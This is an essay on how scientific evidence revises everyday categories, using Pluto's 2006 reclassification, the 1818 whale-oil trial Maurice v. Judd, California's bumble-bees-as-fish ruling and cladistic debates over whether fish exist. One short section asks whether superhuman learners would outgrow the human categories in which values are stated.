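# How science revises everyday categories, and whether superhuman learners would outgrow human ones

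## What does it mean for evidence to change a category?

Conceptual change is revision of the concepts people think with, rather than of particular beliefs they state using those concepts. Psychologists study it in children and students. Historians and philosophers study it in science, where better evidence has repeatedly led specialists to regroup familiar things. Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, mineralogists found that jade is two minerals, and physicists separated heat from temperature. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently taken up the subject too. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) asks whether a machine that learned from raw experience, without supervision, would find the concepts that people have found, and notes that those concepts keep shifting. The answer matters outside psychology and engineering because people write laws and moral rules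 in everyday categories, and a machine must be able to apply those categories to follow the rules.

### Concepts, categories and kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines a concept more fully as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with other concepts in deliberate thought. For example, someone who has the concepts of a bird and of flying can think that birds fly. Shea distinguishes the concept from the information a thinker stores with it. A child who learns that birds have feathers adds to this information, but the child's concept still refers to the same animals.

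A category is the grouping that a concept marks out. Its extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "bird" is every bird, including those nobody has seen. Folk categories are the ones that ordinary speakers use without scientific training.

People can be wrong about what an everyday category covers. Shea gives the example of a layperson who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles. According to externalism, the layperson's concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, because facts outside a thinker's head help to determine what a concept refers to. A sceptic about conceptual change can therefore argue, in almost every historical case, that perhaps the category never changed and people only discovered what it had always covered.

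Some categories let people infer more than others. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Someone who knows that an animal is a dog can predict a good deal about it without checking, but little else follows from knowing that an object is round and green. A natural kind is a category whose members share causes or structure, so that people can infer much from membership. Daly (2011), in *Natural kinds*, writes that rabbits form one natural kind and samples of gold another, but the contents of dustbins do not.

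Philosophers disagree about what unites the members of a natural kind. Some look for an essence, a property that every member has and nothing else has, such as the molecular make-up of water. Khalidi finds a looser account more plausible, in which the members share a cluster of properties that some causal mechanism holds together, and no single property is indispensable. Antirealists deny that natural kinds exist. They have to explain why some classifications support much better predictions than others without saying that those classifications match divisions in the world.

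The first reason to care how people draw their categories is that categories help them make predictions. *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) points out that people can infer from the statement that aardvarks are mammals that aardvarks bear live young. They can do so without ever having watched an aardvark give birth, because the category lets them infer unobserved properties from observed ones.

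Rules, laws and goals depend on categories in much the same way. A law against killing songbirds names a category, and readers have to work out which birds belong to it, even though most of those birds hatched after the law passed. Hu gives an everyday example in which one agent tells another that avocados are edible. The speaker cannot show the hearer every avocado in the world, so the hearer has to reconstruct nearly the same boundary for the category from a few examples or a short description. People who share a world can usually do this. If the hearer drew the boundary elsewhere, the advice would go wrong even though both understood every word.

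### New facts and new concepts

Most learning leaves categories unchanged. When a doctor tells someone that arthritis affects only joints, the person corrects a belief and can state the correction in words they already know. Conceptual change is rarer and harder because the learner has to change the vocabulary they would use to state what they learned.

Better evidence can have any of five results for a category:

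- The category splits. Galileo replaced a general notion of speed with two, average velocity and instantaneous velocity.
- It merges with another. Aristotle held the natural motion of a falling stone and the violent motion of a thrown one to be different in kind; later physics has a single category for both.
- Its boundary moves. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that left Pluto outside.
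- People abandon it. Medicine gave up the four humors, the bodily fluids by which physicians once explained illness and temperament.
- It survives as a folk category beside the scientific one. Chemists define water as H2O, and ordinary speakers go on using "water" by other criteria.

In a split, which psychologists call differentiation, the old concept looks incoherent from the standpoint of the new theory and plays no part in it, according to Smith in *Conceptual Change*. By contrast, someone who divides dogs into terriers and spaniels still has the category of dogs. Galileo's distinction between average and instantaneous velocity shows why a single concept of speed is incoherent. A car that covers 100 kilometres in two hours has an average velocity of 50 kilometres an hour, but an instantaneous velocity of zero whenever it waits at a red light. For someone with only one concept of speed,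 the question of how fast the car was going has two correct answers that contradict each other.

The corresponding term for a merger is coalescence. Smith reserves it for cases in which the old theory held the things to be fundamentally different, and in which the properties that define the new category were not essential to either of the old ones. Grouping chairs and tables as "furniture" doesn't qualify, because it only requires noticing what they have in common. Carey credits Galileo with merging Aristotle's two kinds of motion, while Smith credits Newton, who brought planetary orbits, free fall and projectiles together as accelerated motion. Smith adds that such changes happen together. Physicists could not unite falling and thrown bodies as accelerated without also separating accelerated motion from uniform motion. The new concepts depend on each other, so a learner cannot adopt them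 one at a time, and they need not correspond one to one with the old ones. Philosophers call two theories incommensurable when nobody can translate the terms of one, term by term, into those of the other. Carey's example is the pair of rival theories of burning, one based on oxygen and the other on phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off.

The line between a new belief and a new concept is blurry. Carey treats many of the differences as matters of degree and looks at which properties a thinker takes to be deepest, in that they explain the rest. A concept can change at this level and still apply to the same things. When Newton realised that weight is a relation between objects rather than a property of a single object, the same things still counted as heavy.

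A category can also survive the evidence, which is easy to overlook because nothing seems to change. Khalidi reports experiments that Malt published in 1994, in which adults judged whether various liquids were water and how much H2O they contained. The two sets of answers did not match. People thought tea and saliva were almost entirely H2O but did not count them as water, though they did count sewer water and radiator water, which contain much less. Function, source and location all seemed to affect their judgments. So people who know the chemistry do not rely on it alone when they call something water.

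### Pluto and the vote of 2006

The word "planet" comes from the Greek for wanderers, lights that moved differently from the other stars. Mann (2026), in *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago*, traces how the list of planets grew. The telescope showed that the wanderers orbited the Sun, as the Earth does, and astronomers added Uranus in 1781, Neptune in 1846 and Pluto after Clyde Tombaugh discovered it in 1930. By the turn of the millennium they knew that Pluto was one of thousands of frozen bodies in a region called the Kuiper Belt. In 2005 a team found another, Eris, which is slightly smaller than Pluto in diameter but about 25 percent more massive. If Pluto was on the list, it was hard to justify leaving out Eris, and nobody knew how many more bodies would follow.

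On 24 August 2006 in Prague, members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which rules on astronomical names, adopted a definition of "planet". Under this definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit" (IAU, 2006). Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the IAU put it in a new class of "dwarf planets", which it treats as distinct from planets despite the name. The majority for the definition was so large that nobody counted the votes. The recorded vote of 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions, was on the separate resolution about Pluto.

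Astronomers reclassified Pluto because they had learned about its neighbours, and the old list of planets had come to look arbitrary. No observation of Pluto itself forced the change. The discoveries also did not determine where the new boundary should go. In *Pluto still isn't a planet—unless Earth's moon is, too*, Mike Brown, the discoverer of Eris, describes two ways to classify bodies. Astronomers can do it dynamically, by where and how the bodies orbit, or geophysically, by whether they are round and have features such as volcanoes. The geophysical test would make Pluto a planet again. It would also admit the Earth's Moon and, on one count that Brown cites, an asteroid, seventeen moons of the outer planets and between ten and 200 Kuiper Belt objects.

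Brown thinks the Moon settles the matter, because anyone who refuses to call it a planet is already relying on its orbit. He appeals to 500 years of usage, but usage also counted Pluto as a planet for 76 of those years, so it isn't enough to prove his case. A 2024 proposal by Jean-Luc Margot and two colleagues, which Mann describes, gives the dynamical boundary better support. Critics had complained that not even the Earth or Jupiter has an empty orbit. Margot's group replaced the vague condition with a calculation that uses a body's mass and its distance from its star to determine whether it could clear other objects from its orbit, given enough time. The results show a wide gap between bodies like Mercury and Jupiter and bodies like Pluto and Eris. We would hope to see such a gap if the boundary followed a division in nature, at least for someone who wants to understand orbits, though a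 geologist may want to understand something else.

The dispute has continued since the vote. Scientific American reported in 2026 that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had told a Senate committee that he was in the camp of "make Pluto a planet again", partly so that Tombaugh would get the credit. Meanwhile, the new class is in use. NDTV's *Pluto's Demotion Revisited* (2026) lists five recognised dwarf planets and a candidate from the Rubin Observatory in Chile, perhaps 600 to 1,500 kilometres wide. Because the class exists, nobody needs to consider whether the candidate is a tenth planet.

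Objects outside the solar system are harder to classify. The 2006 definition of a planet applies only to bodies that orbit the Sun, so it doesn't cover the roughly 6,000 known worlds around other stars. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for those in 2018. In 2026 astronomers announced a body almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, an object too heavy to be a planet and too light to be a star. The brown dwarf itself orbits a star. One of the discoverers polled just over 100 colleagues on what to call the new body. According to Mann, 5 percent chose "moon", 20 percent chose "planet" and around 60 percent chose a new word, "exosatellite".

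### From human revisions to machine ones

Cases like these suggest an argument about superhuman learners, which are systems that predict or act better than the best people in their domain.

1. Human categories have changed as evidence improved.
2. Superhuman learners will have better evidence than people have, and more computation with which to work on it.
3. So their categories will differ from human ones.
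4. People state their values in human categories.
5. So those values may lose their object when such a learner takes them up.

A patient in an earlier century might have left instructions to keep his black bile in balance, but a modern doctor could not follow them because there is no black bile to balance. An artificial agent faces a similar problem, which researchers call an ontological crisis, when its goal refers to things that its improved model of the world no longer contains. Some revisions do less damage. A treaty to protect the planets, for example, would only need a ruling on whether it still covered Pluto.

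The argument is an induction from history, and it could fail at three points even if better evidence and more computation do arrive.

Scientific evidence might not change the categories that values use. Scientists measure planets, motions and bodily fluids, but people care most about such things as persons, suffering, marriage and fairness. Some of these categories rest on convention. A society decides who is married, and no measurement could show that it was mistaken. Researchers can still study conventional categories, and Khalidi notes that married and unmarried men in many societies differ in life expectancy and rates of imprisonment. Mental categories seem more open to revision. Some philosophers hold that "memory" lumps together memory for events and memory for facts, and others suspect that "emotion" is too broad while "fear" is sound. Still, Khalidi judges that none of the central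 mental categories has been widely discredited.

A learner might also keep the old category beside the new one. Malt's subjects did so with water, and Alice Zurlo, an astrophysicist whom Mann interviewed, accepts the 2006 vote but says that Pluto will always be a planet to her. A machine that could still identify what the old category covered could serve a value that people had stated in the old terms, even if it didn't use those terms in its own predictions. But a machine might not keep the old category, since it would not have grown up with it as people do.

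It is also uncertain whether better learners would agree with each other. Hu observes that peoples on different continents, with no common schooling, arrived at something like the concept of water, as one would expect if regularities in the world shape the categories of anyone who studies it. Machines might then share the human categories that already follow such regularities. Khalidi describes pluralists who think that there are more natural kinds than human classifications can capture. If they are right, equally well-informed learners could settle on different categories, because these would depend not only on evidence but also on each learner's purposes and training, and on the people who chose both.

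## How did whales stop being fish?

English speakers once called almost any animal that lived in water a fish. This use survives in "starfish", "jellyfish" and "shellfish", none of which has a backbone. In this sense a whale was a fish, and sorting animals by where they live was sensible. Someone who knows that an animal lives in the sea knows where to look for it and roughly what equipment they need to catch it. They can also guess that it has fins and a tapering body, but they are less likely to guess its internal anatomy correctly.

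In the fourth century BC, Aristotle observed that whales and dolphins bear live young, as humans and horses do, and he recognised them as a natural group that has a lot in common with four-footed animals. But he ranked them below the reptiles because they had no legs. Some of the best evidence for grouping whales with land mammals was therefore available about two thousand years before zoologists acted on it. Besides the evidence, they needed a reason to give more weight to how an animal breathes and bears its young than to its legs or fins.

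### Linnaeus and the mammals

Carl Linnaeus, a Swedish naturalist, moved whales from the fish to the mammals in his *Systema Naturae* of 1758. He divided animals into six classes, mainly by their hearts, blood, breathing and reproduction. Fish had cold red blood, gills and a heart with a single ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood out. Mammals, which he named after *mamma*, the Latin for breast, had warm red blood, lungs and a heart with two ventricles, and the females bore live young and fed them milk. Whales have all the traits he used to define mammals.

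Linnaeus still had to distinguish whales from other mammals. His Latin entry for *Cete* (1758) does so by their blowholes on top of the head, and their pectoral fins and horizontal tail fin without claws. Fins had been a main reason for calling a whale a fish, but in the new system they only distinguished one order of mammals from the rest. Linnaeus changed which properties counted as most fundamental without having to deny anything earlier observers had seen. Carey looks for this kind of shift when distinguishing a change of concept from a change of belief.

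Classifying animals by their hearts and blood might seem as arbitrary as classifying them by habitat. The case for it is that these properties come together and bring others with them. In May 1820 the New York naturalist Samuel Mitchill wrote to a man who was exhibiting the carcass of a right whale killed off Sandy Hook. Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* reprints the letter. Mitchill pointed out that the whale had a passage to the inner ear, much like a seal's. It had eyelids as distinct as those of a cow, whereas fish can never close their eyes. Its front fins lacked the fan of bony rays that a fish has. They contained a shoulder blade, an arm, a wrist and an imperfect hand, all wrapped in skin like a hand in a mitten. (He also discussed the clams it had been eating, which have no bearing on the question.)

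A zoologist who counted whales as mammals could have predicted the eyelids and arm bones before seeing the carcass, while one who counted them as fish would have got both wrong. That is a good reason for zoologists to prefer Linnaeus's grouping. Biologists now classify by common descent, which has caused trouble for the category of fish, but whales have remained mammals. It is less clear why people with no interest in whale anatomy should have stopped calling whales fish.

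### Three barrels of oil

Sixty years after Linnaeus stopped classifying whales as fish, a New York jury decided that they were fish, at least for the purpose of selling oil. To protect the public from contaminated oil, the state's legislators had required sellers to have all fish oil gauged, inspected and branded. Inspectors could collect a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd bought three such barrels of whale oil, and an inspector named James Maurice sued him for $75, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts in *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*. Judd argued that whale oil was not fish oil. The historian D. Graham Burnett, whose book *Trying Leviathan* (2007) is about the case, describes him as a crafty shopkeeper who knew a little comparative anatomy.

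The Mayor's Court heard the case on 30 and 31 December 1818. Mitchill, a Columbia professor and former United States senator, testified for Judd. He said that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise.

Maurice's lawyers had a case that could win even if Mitchill was right. Lateral Magazine's *When whales were fish* quotes the opening by one of them, a Mr Anthon, who told the jury to interpret the statute by "common and popular usage" and not by the learned opinions of naturalists. The lawyers cited scripture and presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil. The jurors deliberated for 15 minutes and found for Maurice.

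Judd asked for a new trial. Richard Riker, who had presided, knew that a new fish oil bill was before the legislature, and he put off his decision until it passed. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker took this as implicit confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused Judd's motion. This inference was not strong, since legislators also amend laws to clarify what they originally meant. But whalers got their oil from blubber and from the heads of sperm whales, so under the new law inspectors no longer had to decide whether whales were fish. Maurice resigned because he thought the post was no longer worth having.

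Much of what we know about the testimony comes from a pamphlet that William Sampson, Maurice's other lawyer, published in 1819. Sampson called it an accurate report, but he was not neutral, since he had won the case.

### Who knew what a whale was?

Burnett organises his account around four groups of people who New Yorkers of the time thought knew something about whales. They were ordinary citizens, naturalists trained from books, whalemen and fishermen, and "men of affairs", the wealthy traders in whale and fish products. He finds that each group had a plausible idea of what a whale was, and that each idea suited the group's work.

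The accounts would naturally differ, because people needed to know different things about whales. Mitchill wanted to predict from an animal's category what he would find inside it. A whaler needed to know where a whale would surface and how it would behave once harpooned. A merchant had to sort oils more than animals, and Burnett says that traders drew fine distinctions for the factory and the market. Most other New Yorkers had little need to know whale anatomy to buy oil or to read a statute written in their own language.

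The whalers are the most instructive of the four groups. They found whales by their spouts and had butchered many, so they almost certainly knew that whales breathe air. Yet a Baltimore newspaper of 1 January 1819, which the Headliners Foundation also reprints, reported that the whale had kept his throne as king of the fishes with the help of "his old friends, the whalers". The report is plainly playful, and it doesn't show how many whalers testified or exactly what they said. If it is even roughly right, people with first-hand evidence about whales kept calling them fish because the evidence did not bear on what they used the category for.

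Another historian, Thomas Bender, offers a less flattering explanation in a reply to Burnett. He thinks those who called the whale a fish at the trial relied on naive empiricism, trusting what they could inspect themselves and ignoring theory and hidden characteristics. P. T. Barnum later made money from the same attitude by inviting the public to judge his "feejee mermaid" for themselves. Bender's explanation fits the jury's confidence, but it doesn't separate the two sides very well, because Mitchill also appealed to what people could see. He wrote in his 1820 letter that anyone could check the whale's eyelids by going to look. A visitor to the carcass could see both the eyelids and the fins, and needed some theory of animals to know which mattered more.

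Accounts differ on how settled the theory was in 1818. Mitchill claimed that no serious person disagreed with him, and Lateral Magazine also presents the trial as popular opinion lagging behind a scientific consensus. Burnett argues that taxonomy was messy and contested in the century between Linnaeus and Darwin, and that historians have wrongly treated the period as its golden age. Naturalists could have agreed about whales while disagreeing about the principles of classification, but a juror who heard that experts had settled the order of nature would have had some reason to doubt it.

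### What was the jury deciding?

Jurors don't publish their reasons, so we can only try to infer from the verdict which question they were answering. If they were deciding a fact about whales, they were wrong, because whales have lungs and bear live young regardless of what a New York jury believes.

They may instead have been deciding what a word meant. An externalist could say that this makes no difference, because ordinary speakers had always used "fish" for animals with the same underlying nature as cod and herring, and so were mistaken about whales as Shea's layperson is mistaken about arthritis. But the layperson accepts correction from doctors, and Anthon in effect argued that New Yorkers who traded in oil had never agreed to be corrected by naturalists. If they used "fish" for sea creatures in general, then naturalists had narrowed the word's meaning. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte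 holds that such changes are usually decisions about how to use a word, rather than discoveries of what it meant all along.

The jurors could have accepted everything Mitchill told them and still reached their verdict, because the inspection law covered "fish oil", and a compound term doesn't always mean what its parts suggest. People in the same trade sold "whalebone", which is baleen, not bone.

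The jurors may instead have considered the law's purpose. Someone who buys contaminated whale oil is no better off than someone who buys contaminated cod oil, so Judd's barrels needed inspecting whatever they came from. Legislators dropped whale oil from the law soon afterwards, which counts against this reading, though they may have changed their minds. The law's wording and its purpose both favoured Maurice, and either would explain a quick verdict.

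The case bears on what happens to values when people revise the categories they used to state them. New Yorkers wanted clean oil, and Linnaeus's discoveries about whales gave them no reason to stop wanting it. The reclassification made it unclear which barrels the law covered. A court could settle this by asking how people spoke and what they had wanted from the law, and legislators could then reword the law so that it didn't depend on whether whales were fish.

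### Bumble bees in California

Courts can also move a category away from both science and common usage. In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that bumble bees can qualify for protection as fish under the state's endangered species law.

The 1984 law covers any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant" and does not mention insects. However, a general definition elsewhere in the state's Fish and Game Code extends "fish" to molluscs, crustaceans, amphibians and invertebrates. Legislators added the last two groups in 1969, and officials who supported the change wanted to regulate the taking of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and frogs. In 2018 conservation groups petitioned the state to list four species of bumble bee as endangered. The Fish and Game Commission accepted the bees as candidates the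 next year, and almond growers and other farming groups sued. A trial judge agreed with them that the definition of fish covered only marine invertebrates.

The appeal judges reversed that decision, relying heavily on the earlier listing of a snail. In 1980 the Commission had listed the Trinity bristle snail, which lives on land, as rare. The law then in force covered only birds, mammals, fish, amphibians and reptiles, so the snail could only have qualified as a fish. When legislators replaced that law in 1984, they made every animal already listed as rare a threatened species. The judges concluded that the legislators had thereby accepted that a "fish" could live on land, and that the definition therefore did not exclude bees.

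The law's history complicates this argument. In 1980 a state office had blocked the Commission from listing three butterflies, reasoning that insects were not fish. An early draft of the 1984 law named invertebrates, but legislators removed the word. The judges accepted the wildlife department's explanation that the word was unnecessary because "fish" already included invertebrates, but a Senate committee at the time had understood the bill to exclude them. In 1998 the state's attorney general published an opinion that insects were not eligible for listing. Listing amphibians separately is also odd if they are already fish. The judges conceded that the definition was ambiguous and relied on a rule that courts should read conservation laws liberally to serve their purpose.

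The bees' legal status depended on a definition, a listing decision and the aims of a statute, not on any new discovery about bees. A beekeeper could not have learned from a dictionary or a zoology textbook whether the law applied, and critics thought this was what was wrong with it. *Bumblebees can be protected as fish, California court rules* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) quotes a builders' association warning that the definition could criminalise anyone who had swatted a fly without a fishing licence.

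The state's Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in September 2022. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye wrote separately that the refusal neither endorsed nor rejected the ruling, but predicted that some people would take it to mean that bees are fish. She noted that courts have often given words in statutes surprising meanings. In 1818, the year of Judd's trial, the United States Supreme Court decided that the "seas" in one law did not have to contain water. She added that California's legislators could change the definition of fish if they disliked the result.

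## Is there still such a thing as a fish?

Linnaeus classified animals by the traits they shared. Many of his groups have lasted because animals that share traits often share ancestors. But distant relatives sometimes evolve similar bodies, as tuna and dolphins did, and some animals change so much that they no longer look like their closest relatives. The German entomologist Willi Hennig wanted biologists to define groups by ancestry alone. He began to work out how in 1945, as a prisoner of war, and published his method in German in 1950 and in English in 1966. The method, called cladistics, is now the dominant way biologists define groups larger than a species, and under its rules fish are not a group.

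### Hennig's rule

Hennig's rule is that a group must be a clade, also called a monophyletic group, which is an ancestor and all of its descendants. A paraphyletic group contains an ancestor but only some of its descendants. A polyphyletic group contains animals from separate branches but leaves out the ancestor that connects them. Flying animals are polyphyletic, because birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately and their last common ancestor could not fly.

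Before biologists can apply the rule, they have to work out which animals descended from which. They can't observe the ancestors, so they infer the tree from fossils and from the traits and genes of living animals. Hennig saw that only some shared traits are evidence of a branch. A shared derived trait is evidence because it first appeared in an ancestor that the animals don't share with their more distant relatives. A shared ancestral trait is older, and those relatives may have kept it too. Birds and mammals both have backbones, but so do frogs and lizards, so the backbone is no reason to think that birds and mammals are especially close. To find out which traits are old, biologists compare the animals with a more distant relative. If that relative also has the trait, the trait probably arose before the other animals diverged.

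### A tree of five animals

Take a shark, a salmon, a lungfish, a cow and a whale. (A lungfish is a freshwater animal with fins, gills and lungs.) A lamprey, which has no jaws, can serve as the outsider. It has gills, so gills are an ancestral trait, and the fact that sharks, salmon and lungfish all have them tells us nothing about how to arrange the five. Three derived traits are more helpful:

1. The salmon, lungfish, cow and whale all have an air-filled organ that develops from the gut. It is a swim bladder in the salmon and a pair of lungs in the cow. Sharks have nothing of the kind, so the other four form a branch.
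2. In the lungfish, cow and whale, a single bone connects the front fin or limb to the shoulder. A salmon's fin has several small bones at its base. The lungfish, cow and whale therefore form a smaller branch.
3. The cow and the whale feed their young on milk, so they form a smaller branch still.

A real analysis would use many more traits, as well as DNA, but it would give the same tree. In the notation below, each pair of brackets encloses a clade:

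(shark, (salmon, (lungfish, (cow, whale))))

How closely two animals are related depends on how recently their last common ancestor lived. The lungfish and the cow share an ancestor that lived after the salmon's line had split off, so a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. The philosopher of science John Dupré observes in *Scientific Classification* that a lungfish is also closer to a whale or a human than to a salmon or a tuna. A lungfish looks more like a salmon than a cow because it and the salmon kept the fins and gills that the cow's ancestors lost. This likeness is partly superficial, though. Carr (2020) notes in *Evolution & Phylogeny of "Fish"* that the anatomy of lungfish more closely resembles that of land vertebrates.

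The tree shows what is wrong with fish as a group:

| Group | Members among the five | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Jawed vertebrates | shark, salmon, lungfish, cow, whale | clade |
| Fish in the ordinary sense | shark, salmon, lungfish | paraphyletic |
| Fish with whales added | shark, salmon, lungfish, whale | polyphyletic |
| Mammals | cow, whale | clade |

Dropping the lungfish from the ordinary group would not make it a clade, because the last common ancestor of sharks and salmon is also an ancestor of cows. Biologists would have to count cows, whales and people as fish, or restrict the word to one branch. One such branch is the ray-finned fish, a clade that includes salmon and the great majority of living fish, but not sharks.

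Adding only whales to the fish makes the category worse, because its members no longer form a connected part of the evolutionary tree. Ordinary fish do form one, which consists of the jawed vertebrates minus the branch of land vertebrates. To include whales, we would have to remove that branch and then add back one small part of it. The resulting group would leave out cows, the last common ancestor of cows and whales, and a long line of earlier ancestors that also lived on land. Whales share a streamlined body with sharks and salmon because the ancestors of whales evolved one after returning to the sea.

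### What happened to the fish the whales had left

Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish in the eighteenth century, and about two hundred years later they stopped using fish as a formal group. This makes it hard to say what science has shown about whales and fish. Taylor (2019) argues in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears* that biology does not answer the question. Biologists do not classify whales as fish, but in their formal taxonomy they don't classify herring as fish either. To classify whales as *not* fish, they would need a category of fish that excludes whales. Taylor points out that science has no category of beautiful paintings either, yet nobody concludes that science has shown that *The Last Supper* is not a beautiful painting.

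Whales are mammals, but nothing in modern biology prevents a mammal from also being a fish. If "fish" meant the smallest clade that contains both sharks and salmon, every mammal would be a fish. Linnaeus had a class of fish and excluded whales from it. Teachers who tell children that science has discovered that whales are not fish are repeating a result from his classification system, which biologists have since replaced.

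Like fish, reptiles are a paraphyletic group if birds are excluded, because crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Birds are a clade, and biologists only had to move them inside the reptile branch. Mammals are also a clade, but Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that "mammal" entered everyday English from scientific taxonomy, so it is weaker evidence that a folk category can survive scientific revision.

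A folk category based on resemblance matches a clade if no member of the clade has changed beyond recognition and no outsider has come to look like a member. Birds nearly meet both conditions, at least for English speakers. *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran, 1998) reports that the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala count bats as birds. The Rofaifo of New Guinea group the cassowary, a large flightless bird, with the mammals. Fish meet neither condition. One branch moved onto land and lost its fins and gills, and some of its descendants returned to the water and came to look like fish again.

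### Dupré changes his mind

Biologists can do without the category "fish", but ordinary speakers may still have reasons to keep it. Dupré once argued that whales were fish, because "fish" is an everyday word and people used to apply it to whales. In *Are Whales Fish?*, an extract from a chapter published in 1999, he takes this back. Almost all educated speakers now refuse to call a whale a fish, and he had come to doubt that anyone could show such a well-established folk belief to be wrong. He therefore concludes, without relying on any fact about whales themselves, that they used to be fish but no longer are. He still thinks people stopped calling whales fish for a bad reason, which was that they believed scientists had found out what a fish is.

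He has good grounds for this doubt. Dictionaries define fish as cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, but some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, and one lungfish gets only 10 percent of its oxygen through its gills. Dupré doubts that its descendants would cease to be fish if they lost their gills altogether. Taylor replies that a biological group doesn't need a tidy definition, since few biologists now expect all members of a group to share some defining trait. Taylor's objection to fish as a category is that other groupings serve biologists better.

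Dupré considers the defence that telling children whales are not fish usefully teaches them that whales are mammals, from which they can infer warm blood, live young and milk. He replies that adults could teach this just as well by calling whales "mammalian fish". He is right that these inferences don't require excluding whales from the fish, since they all come from "mammal". But the exclusion does help people who hear only the word "fish", because it lets them expect an animal that gets most of its oxygen from water. A fisherman who expected this of dolphins would not foresee that they could drown in his nets.

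### Taylor's two tests

Taylor thinks everyone should give up the category "fish", including people with no interest in biology. He compares a school photographer, who sorts children by height, with a school cook, who sorts them by diet. Both classifications suit their jobs, and neither is the one correct classification. On this view, a category is legitimate if it serves some purpose and no rival serves that purpose better.

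Biologists tracing how a trait passed down the generations need complete clades. If they left bats out of the mammals, their history of the mammalian forelimb would be incomplete. Taylor considers several other biological uses for a group as large as fish and finds that, for each one, the category is either useless or worse than the corresponding clade.

He then argues that two folk uses of "fish" don't serve their speakers' purposes. Modern speakers exclude whales, he suggests, because they want to agree with a scientific discovery, but there was no such discovery. Whalers included whales, but they needed to know how to hunt and butcher them, and a category that also covered herring and salmon didn't help with that.

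The argument about whalers is fair, but two cases are too few to reject a category that people use for so many things, and Taylor admits that he has not examined the rest. A cook who buys an unfamiliar fish can expect pale, delicate flesh that cooks fast and spoils quickly. Whale meat is dark and more like beef, so a category that excludes whales is more useful to the cook. The New York oil inspectors of 1818, however, had some use for a category that included both whales and cod. Taylor's own tests seem to allow the cook and the inspectors to have separate categories of fish, with different boundaries. The original motive for excluding whales also matters less than he suggests, because people can keep a category for reasons its inventors never had.

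### Are people fish?

The evolutionary biologist David Lahti proposes a compromise in a letter to the journal Inference. Biologists would apply Hennig's rule to the official Latin names of groups and leave everyday words alone. "Fish" could then mean all jawed vertebrates except the tetrapods, which are the land vertebrates and their descendants, including whales. This definition is precise, even though the group is not a clade.

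Lahti was answering Bret Weinstein, a fellow biologist, who wants everyday speech to follow the evolutionary tree. In his reply, Weinstein argues that anyone who counts both sharks and guppies as fish must count people as fish too. He suggests that speakers who want to leave out land vertebrates say "non-tetrapod fish". He compares this change to people learning to accept that the Sun is an ordinary star.

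People would learn something true about their ancestry from Weinstein's category, but it would support few of the inferences they now draw from the word "fish". Someone told that an animal was a fish could expect it to have a backbone and jaws, but could not tell whether it had fins or feathers. With Lahti's category, people can still infer fins and gills. These traits are ancestral, so they are poor evidence that animals belong to the same branch of the evolutionary tree, but most people who buy or catch fish are not trying to reconstruct that tree. His definition needs a small change, because it excludes lampreys, which have no jaws but which most people call fish.

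Lahti also points out that Hennig's rule leaves biologists with decisions to make. If they discovered a lineage of birds that had lost its feathers, the rule would let them either keep calling its members birds or give the lineage a new name and redraw the groups around it. Biologists also don't know whether people are amphibians, because that depends on whether the ancestors of frogs and salamanders branched off before or after our own.

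### Soares, Davis and the dolphins

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a Twitter thread in June 2021 that dolphins are fish under either of two definitions. If ancestry defines "fish", he wrote, then all mammals are fish, including dolphins. If that is absurd, people should define the word by features that matter to them, and it will naturally cover everything that swims. The programmer Zack Davis quotes the thread in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021).

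This overlooks categories that follow ancestry without being complete clades. Davis (2021) argues in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* that a good category of animals will usually be a connected part of the tree, but can leave out a branch that has changed a great deal. Land vertebrates acquired many adaptations to life on land, so it makes sense to have a word for their relatives that stayed in the water. That word excludes dolphins because they belong to the land vertebrate branch.

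Davis's main argument is about prediction. An animal's genome is a cause of nearly all its other features, and close relatives have similar genomes. They therefore tend to be alike in many ways, including ways that nobody has checked. Animals that merely live in the same place tend to be alike only where the place demands it. Davis illustrates this with three lists of ten numbers. Suppose that they describe ten features of three animals:

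| Animal | Features 1 to 3 | Features 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Tuna | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Cow | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The dolphin matches the tuna on three of ten features and the cow on seven. Both resemblances are real, and a language might have a word for each. But someone guessing an unknown feature of the dolphin will be right seven times in ten by looking at the cow and only three times in ten by looking at the tuna. Davis's example doesn't name the animals, and the numbers are invented, so they illustrate the argument but don't prove it. Carcasses like the one Mitchill described are better evidence, because a zoologist could have predicted their eyelids and arm bones from other mammals.

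Commenters on Davis's essay objected that habitat also predicts things that ancestry doesn't. For example, explaining why dolphins and fish both swim by undulating their bodies requires considering how water moves. One reader asked what would happen if whales evolved for another billion years until they resembled fish in 99 percent of ways. Davis agreed that grouping them by descent would then be useless. His case for descent therefore depends on how much of their inheritance whales have kept, which at present is most of it.

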